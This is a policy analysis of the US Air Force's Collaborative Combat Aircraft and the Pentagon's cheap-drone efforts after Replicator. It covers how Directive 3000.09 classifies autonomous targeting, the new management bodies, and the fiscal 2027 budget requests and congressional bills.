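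The standard makes it easier to install a rival's software, which gives the Air Force more bargaining power than it would have if each aircraft came with its maker's own. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* also promises "easily updatable software". That will be harder to deliver, because Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features still work. If a CCA had an autonomous targeting mode, a substantially different algorithm could also require a new senior review.

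### What a pilot asks the aircraft to do

The pilot of a crewed fighter is too busy to fly a second aircraft by remote control, so the plan is for the pilot to give a CCA a task, such as searching an area or attacking a particular aircraft, and for the mission autonomy to work out the route, position and timing. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone standing in for a CCA, on a test range. The test showed that the basic arrangement can work, but directing several drones in a battle is far harder.

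Air Force leaders and the press usually call the CCA "semi-autonomous", as Meink did when he announced the production contracts, according to Air Force Times (2026). They generally mean that the aircraft flies itself while a person supervises, which is looser than the directive's definition. For example, Anduril's YFQ-44A made a "semi-autonomous" first flight with no target to select. News reports might also use the term for a CCA that chose its own targets while a pilot watched, but under the directive it would be an autonomous weapon.

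The tests so far fit the stricter definition, since an operator gave the command when a YFQ-44A fired its missile in July. But no publicly reported test has shown a CCA picking out an enemy among friendly aircraft or fighting through heavy jamming.

The autopilot error that caused April's YFQ-42A crash was in the software that flies the aircraft, so the crash is weak evidence of how well a CCA would choose or attack targets. For the same reason, picking the best mission autonomy supplier in 2027 won't remove the risk of similar crashes.

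### When the radio link fails

A cheap drone is often less autonomous than an expensive one in flying and coordination. A CCA has to keep its place near fast-moving fighters, while a small drone may only need to circle. But the cheap drone isn't necessarily less autonomous in targeting, as two cases of a lost radio link show.

Jamming may cut a loitering munition off from its operator while it is searching an area for vehicles. If the operator has already selected a vehicle, the munition can keep homing on it and still be semi-autonomous. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could already do this. If the operator has not selected a target, the munition must either end its search without attacking or attack something that matches a description in its software. If it attacks, it is an autonomous weapon, however simple the software is.

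Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to attack a particular enemy aircraft and then loses contact. The CCA may plan its route, avoid air defenses, maneuver into position and fire on its own. Its software does much more than the munition's, but the CCA is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. If it can no longer tell which aircraft the pilot meant, the directive requires it to end the attack or get more input from an operator, and with the radio out it has to end the attack.

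| After the link is lost | Who selected the target | Category under the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munition homes on the vehicle its operator chose | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition attacks any vehicle that fits a description | Software | Autonomous |
| CCA attacks the aircraft its pilot named | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| CCA loses that aircraft and attacks a similar one | Software | Autonomous |

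Autonomous targeting can be inexpensive, and some forms of it are decades old. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. A radar's transmissions reveal its position, so finding one is much easier than telling an enemy truck from a civilian one.

Commanders may also have a stronger motive to allow autonomous targeting in one-way weapons, because a one-way munition that breaks off an attack is usually lost anyway, while a CCA can fly home with its missiles. A CCA's mistakes could be worse, because it carries larger weapons over much longer distances and will share the sky with American pilots and perhaps with airliners.

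Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks, or how they would identify the ones that had belonged to it. Fast-moving aircraft could scatter even sooner.

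### Numbers, jamming and human control

Three months after Replicator's launch, the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that people would always be in control. Outside experts expected that faster data processing and communication between machines would reduce people to supervisors, especially if armies used swarms.

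The experts' point about numbers is hard to refute. If software presents an operator with 30 targets and the attack has to begin within a minute, the operator has two seconds to review each one. A person still approves every target, but can't exercise much judgment in that time.

Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that needs permission to attack can't do so once it loses contact with its operator. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in use since February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. The evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how people see Russian weapons, but any army facing jamming has the same reason to want this capability.

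In June 2026, the Pentagon said there was no change to worry about. An official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09. The directive requires appropriate human judgment but not a human in the loop, and it provides a route for approving weapons that select their own targets. The official may have been describing current practice correctly, since there are no reports of the United States fielding a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But a practice is easier to change than a rule, and the Pentagon won't say which weapons it has reviewed.

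The Pentagon has also resisted outside limits. In early 2026 it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon wanted vendors in general to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the dispute doesn't prove that it planned fully autonomous weapons, but it does suggest that officials wanted to keep the option open.

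A week after Trump ordered the new version of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had inherited Replicator's drones, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Restrictions on bases would especially affect the CCA because its range is limited. If an accident led Japan to restrict flights from Okinawa, the aircraft would lose much of its value in the war it is being built for.

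The rewrite may also have to define what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, as should the drone that carries out the attack. Otherwise reviewers could examine a Replicator drone or a CCA, find that it attacks only the targets it receives, and never ask whether a person or another program chose them.

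## How the two fit the Pentagon's plans for uncrewed forces

Since Hicks left office, the Pentagon has repeatedly reorganized its work on cheap drones, while the CCA has stayed with the part of the Air Force that buys fighters. For fiscal 2027, the committees that have published figures would give the CCA nearly everything the Air Force requested, but would give the Pentagon's main drone organization only a small part of a far larger request.

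### Who runs each effort

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over Replicator's first effort in 2025, has a wider job than Replicator had. Its director told senators in March 2026 that the group has operators and engineers test uncrewed systems together and helps the services avoid interfering with each other (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). He said the group had shortened development schedules but did not say how many systems it had delivered.

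Like Replicator, the DAWG leaves much of the buying to the services. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called it a "pathfinder" that finds and tests technology, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

People disagree about whether Replicator still exists. A commentary in Defense One says the Pentagon officially dissolved it in late 2025, while Hicks and Sherman say its core "endures". Both are reasonable, because the orders and much of the approach carried over but the original management didn't. One loss is that no official now seems to answer publicly for Hicks's target of "multiple thousands".

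In July 2025, Hegseth had set a different direction for small drones in a memo titled "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". He told the services to treat them as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft, and let commanders in the field buy them. A purchasing program called Drone Dominance followed. In March 2026, DIU director Owen West and Travis Metz were overseeing its purchases, while the DAWG worked on connecting the drones to the services' plans. The number of drones sought had also grown well beyond Replicator's. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army wanted at least a million within two to three years.

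In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of another management post, a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). A portfolio manager oversees a group of related weapons programs, and this one reports to the Pentagon's top leaders instead of to a single service.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the most ambitious successor to Replicator. Combatant commands normally direct forces in operations and rely on the services to train and equip them. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", so that the people who fight with drones also have a say in buying them. A four-star officer would lead it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation first.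 Until then, West, who heads the office that coordinated Replicator, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, are leading a preparatory team called Project Agincourt.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that a four-star command would help the military move fast and would hand responsibility for raising drone units to the services "sometime in the future". The committee describes its bill as "permitting" the command, which is weaker than requiring it.

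None of these bodies appears to have authority over the CCA. Colonel Helfrich, who announced the production contracts in June, heads the Air Force's portfolio of fighters and advanced aircraft. Air Force Secretary Meink raised the fleet goal in September, more than two months after Hegseth ordered the creation of the new portfolio manager position. That is fairly good evidence that the Air Force still controls the program, but this could change. The phrase "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" is broad enough to cover an armed drone jet, and Hegseth wants the new command to speed up the use of drones across the military.

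There is less reason to move the CCA than to move cheap drones, because the CCA already has a service that wants it, a budget line and units preparing to operate it. Small drones have had much less such support. In September Hegseth also announced new military job categories for people who work with autonomous systems, so they can build careers in the field.

### How big each effort is meant to be

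The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, plus $150 million in advance procurement for the 2028 purchase and about $1.37 billion for development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The service had never before included CCA procurement in its budget, though it had spent almost $1.91 billion on development since fiscal 2024.

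The budget documents did not include the number of aircraft. At $27.5 million each, $996.5 million would buy about 36, or fewer because the money also covers some spare parts. At 36 a year, the Air Force would need more than four years of orders to reach its aim of 150, so it would probably have to buy more per year later. Going from 150 to Meink's goal of 500 would cost another $9.6 billion at the same price.

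The Air Force's long-term aim has been about 1,000 CCAs. Kendall reached that planning figure in 2023 by assuming two CCAs for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. The Air Force plans to put CCAs in their own squadrons instead of dividing them among its fighter squadrons. Separate squadrons could send CCAs to whichever fighters needed them, but fighter pilots may get less practice with them than if the aircraft shared a base.

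The Navy and Marine Corps want their own versions of the CCA. The Marines are basing theirs on the much cheaper Valkyrie, so the CCA label may come to cover aircraft with very different prices.

The budget for cheap systems is harder to determine. Hicks and Sherman estimate that Congress put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems in Replicator through the reconciliation law of July 2025. (Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority.) Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion for a similar category. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in showing that their idea caught on, but even their low estimate is four times Replicator's original budget.

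The DAWG's fiscal 2027 request was $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before.

That comparison is misleading because much of the money would not fund the group's own work. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Hurst said the money would pay for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics", which means moving supplies under attack. A better baseline is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. From that baseline, the increase is about fourfold, although the two categories may not match exactly.

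"All unmanned efforts" can't be literally true either, because Hurst listed the CCA under a separate $21 billion, along with munitions and defenses against drones. Buying 1,000 CCAs would cost about $27.5 billion, only half of what the Pentagon requested for the DAWG in one year.

### What Congress has done with the requests

Congress normally authorizes defense programs and recommends amounts for them in a policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and provides the money in an appropriations bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists what three of these bills contained by early September. Its CCA figures are slightly higher than the sum of the Air Force's figures because they include more spare parts.

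| | CCA | DAWG, regular budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon's request | $2.58 billion | $1.00 billion |
| House policy bill | $2.44 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Senate Armed Services Committee's policy bill | $2.58 billion | $1.00 billion |
| House Appropriations Committee's bill | $2.54 billion | $1.00 billion |

The largest proposed cut to the CCA is $140 million, about 5 percent of the request and roughly the price of five aircraft. All three bills would give the DAWG its full $1 billion, which is as much as Replicator was meant to cost over two years.

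But that $1 billion is less than 2 percent of the DAWG's request. The Pentagon asked Congress to provide the other $53.6 billion through a new reconciliation bill, which Congress has not passed. Members of both parties have questioned this approach. Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials in April that priorities belonged in the regular budget or an emergency supplement. In November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the equivalent Senate subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

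Senate appropriators have proposed moving some of the money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill from November, lists an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, spread across the services. If that comes on top of the original $1 billion, the total would be $4 billion, far more than the DAWG has had before and more than the CCA request, but only about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

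The Senate Appropriations Committee had practical reasons for preferring regular money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds to contracts and other obligations almost a year after the law passed. It also argues that companies need steady funding before they will invest in factories. That argument is strong for drones in particular, because a company that expects only one year of orders has little reason to build a production line that will take several years to pay off.

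The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would restrict the DAWG's funds, and Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

None of the fiscal 2027 bills had become law by early December. The government was running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December, and another looked likely. Senator Mike Rounds said his colleagues were discussing an extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

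A stopgap generally continues the previous year's funding and bars the Pentagon from starting new production unless Congress makes an exception. The CCA had no procurement money in the Air Force's 2026 budget, so without an exception the Air Force may have to wait for the money to pay for its first full lot, even though the contractors have begun building aircraft. The DAWG could continue on its 2026 budget, but $225.9 million a year would cover little of what the Pentagon has planned.

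### The argument that they complement each other

Many defense officials treat the CCA and cheap drones as parts of one force. The argument for this view has three main premises.

First, the systems do different jobs. A small drone can't do a CCA's job in the air, and sending a CCA to scout for an infantry company would waste an expensive jet.

This is true of the systems at either end of the price range, but less so of those in the middle. Replicator's second tranche included classified long-range strike weapons, and the Marines' version of the CCA falls between the two extremes. The Air Force is also proposing a program of uncrewed surveillance and strike aircraft called Massed Modular Aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). If these aircraft can fly far enough, they could take over some of the strike missions that the Air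 Force might otherwise give to later CCAs. They would be less able to replace CCAs in air-to-air combat.

The second premise is that the systems need to be replaced at different speeds. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, said drones and defenses against them now evolve in "weeks". He defended funding the DAWG with research money because the Pentagon would be buying small lots of changing designs instead of a single fixed design. The Air Force may fly a CCA for a decade or more and update its software. This is a good reason to manage the two separately, since a drone buyer tied to the CCA's schedule would often receive obsolete equipment.

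The third premise, that a war over Taiwan would require both kinds of system at the same time, is plausible. Small drones launched from Taiwan or nearby ships could attack landing craft, but they couldn't stop Chinese fighters from attacking the ships that launch them. CCAs could help counter the fighters, but the United States would have too few of them to attack hundreds of landing craft as well.

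CCAs and cheap drones do different jobs, so the Pentagon has reasons to buy both. But they still compete for money, and those reasons don't establish how much to spend on each. No public wargame appears to have compared forces of equal cost with different mixes of the two, so the Pentagon's reasons for its particular split remain mostly untested in public.

### The argument that they compete

The opposing argument is that money, factory capacity and senior officials' time are limited, so expanding one effort will tend to hold back the other if both draw on the same supply.

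The record so far shows little direct competition for money between the two. The House bills would trim the CCA slightly while funding the DAWG's regular request in full, but there is no sign that the money cut from the CCA went to drones. The CCA's money is also in the regular budget, while the Pentagon asked for nearly all of the drone money outside it.

That separation may not last. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would add about $92 billion to the regular request for favored areas, including drones and munitions, yet its total is almost exactly what the Pentagon requested. The committee must therefore have cut or postponed about $92 billion of other spending, partly by paying for some large warships in installments. Moving drones into the regular budget would give them steadier funding, but they would also compete for money with everything else there, including the CCA.

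CCAs probably compete for money most directly with crewed fighters. In May 2026 the Air Force had 1,098 fighters, below the legal minimum of 1,145. It wants 1,558 by 2035, under a broader count that includes backup aircraft. The House and Senate policy bills would both exclude CCAs from the count, so buying them would not help the service meet the legal minimum. The service also says CCAs will support crewed fighters, not replace them. An F-35A costs about as much as three CCAs, and the legal minimum gives the Air Force a reason to protect the F-35 when money is tight.

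Missiles also strain the budget. The Pentagon asked for 1,811 AIM-120s in fiscal 2027, and 1,667 of them depended on reconciliation money. Crewed fighters carry these missiles too, so CCAs will add to demand for a weapon the Pentagon already wants many more of. The Senate committee's bill would put a large AIM-120 purchase in the regular budget, as part of a $40.6 billion effort to expand production of several munitions. The $40.6 billion is about 16 times the CCA request, so munitions could squeeze the CCA's funding more than cheap drones do, even though the aircraft needs some of those munitions to fight.

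There is little evidence that the two programs compete for factories. Anduril builds its CCA on a dedicated line in Ohio, and a large order for small drones would not directly take space there. But it could draw on the same company's engineers, managers and cash. General Atomics and most of the small-drone makers don't have this conflict, though they may share suppliers of electronics and other parts.

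Anduril also has some access to the people deciding what the Pentagon does next. Its co-founder, Palmer Luckey, was a guest at Hegseth's September speech and will co-direct Project Meridian, a new Pentagon study of future warfare, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Anduril could gain from more spending on CCAs, small drones or both, so Luckey's advice on the balance between them deserves some caution.

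Senior officials' attention matters more to cheap drones than to the CCA. Replicator's successors have relied on Hegseth much as Replicator relied on Hicks. The Air Force awarded the CCA's production contracts four months early, in a year when Hegseth was reorganizing other drone programs, which suggests that his focus on cheap drones did the CCA little harm. A new secretary with other priorities would threaten the DAWG more than the CCA, especially while most of the DAWG's planned budget depends on a bill that Congress has not passed.
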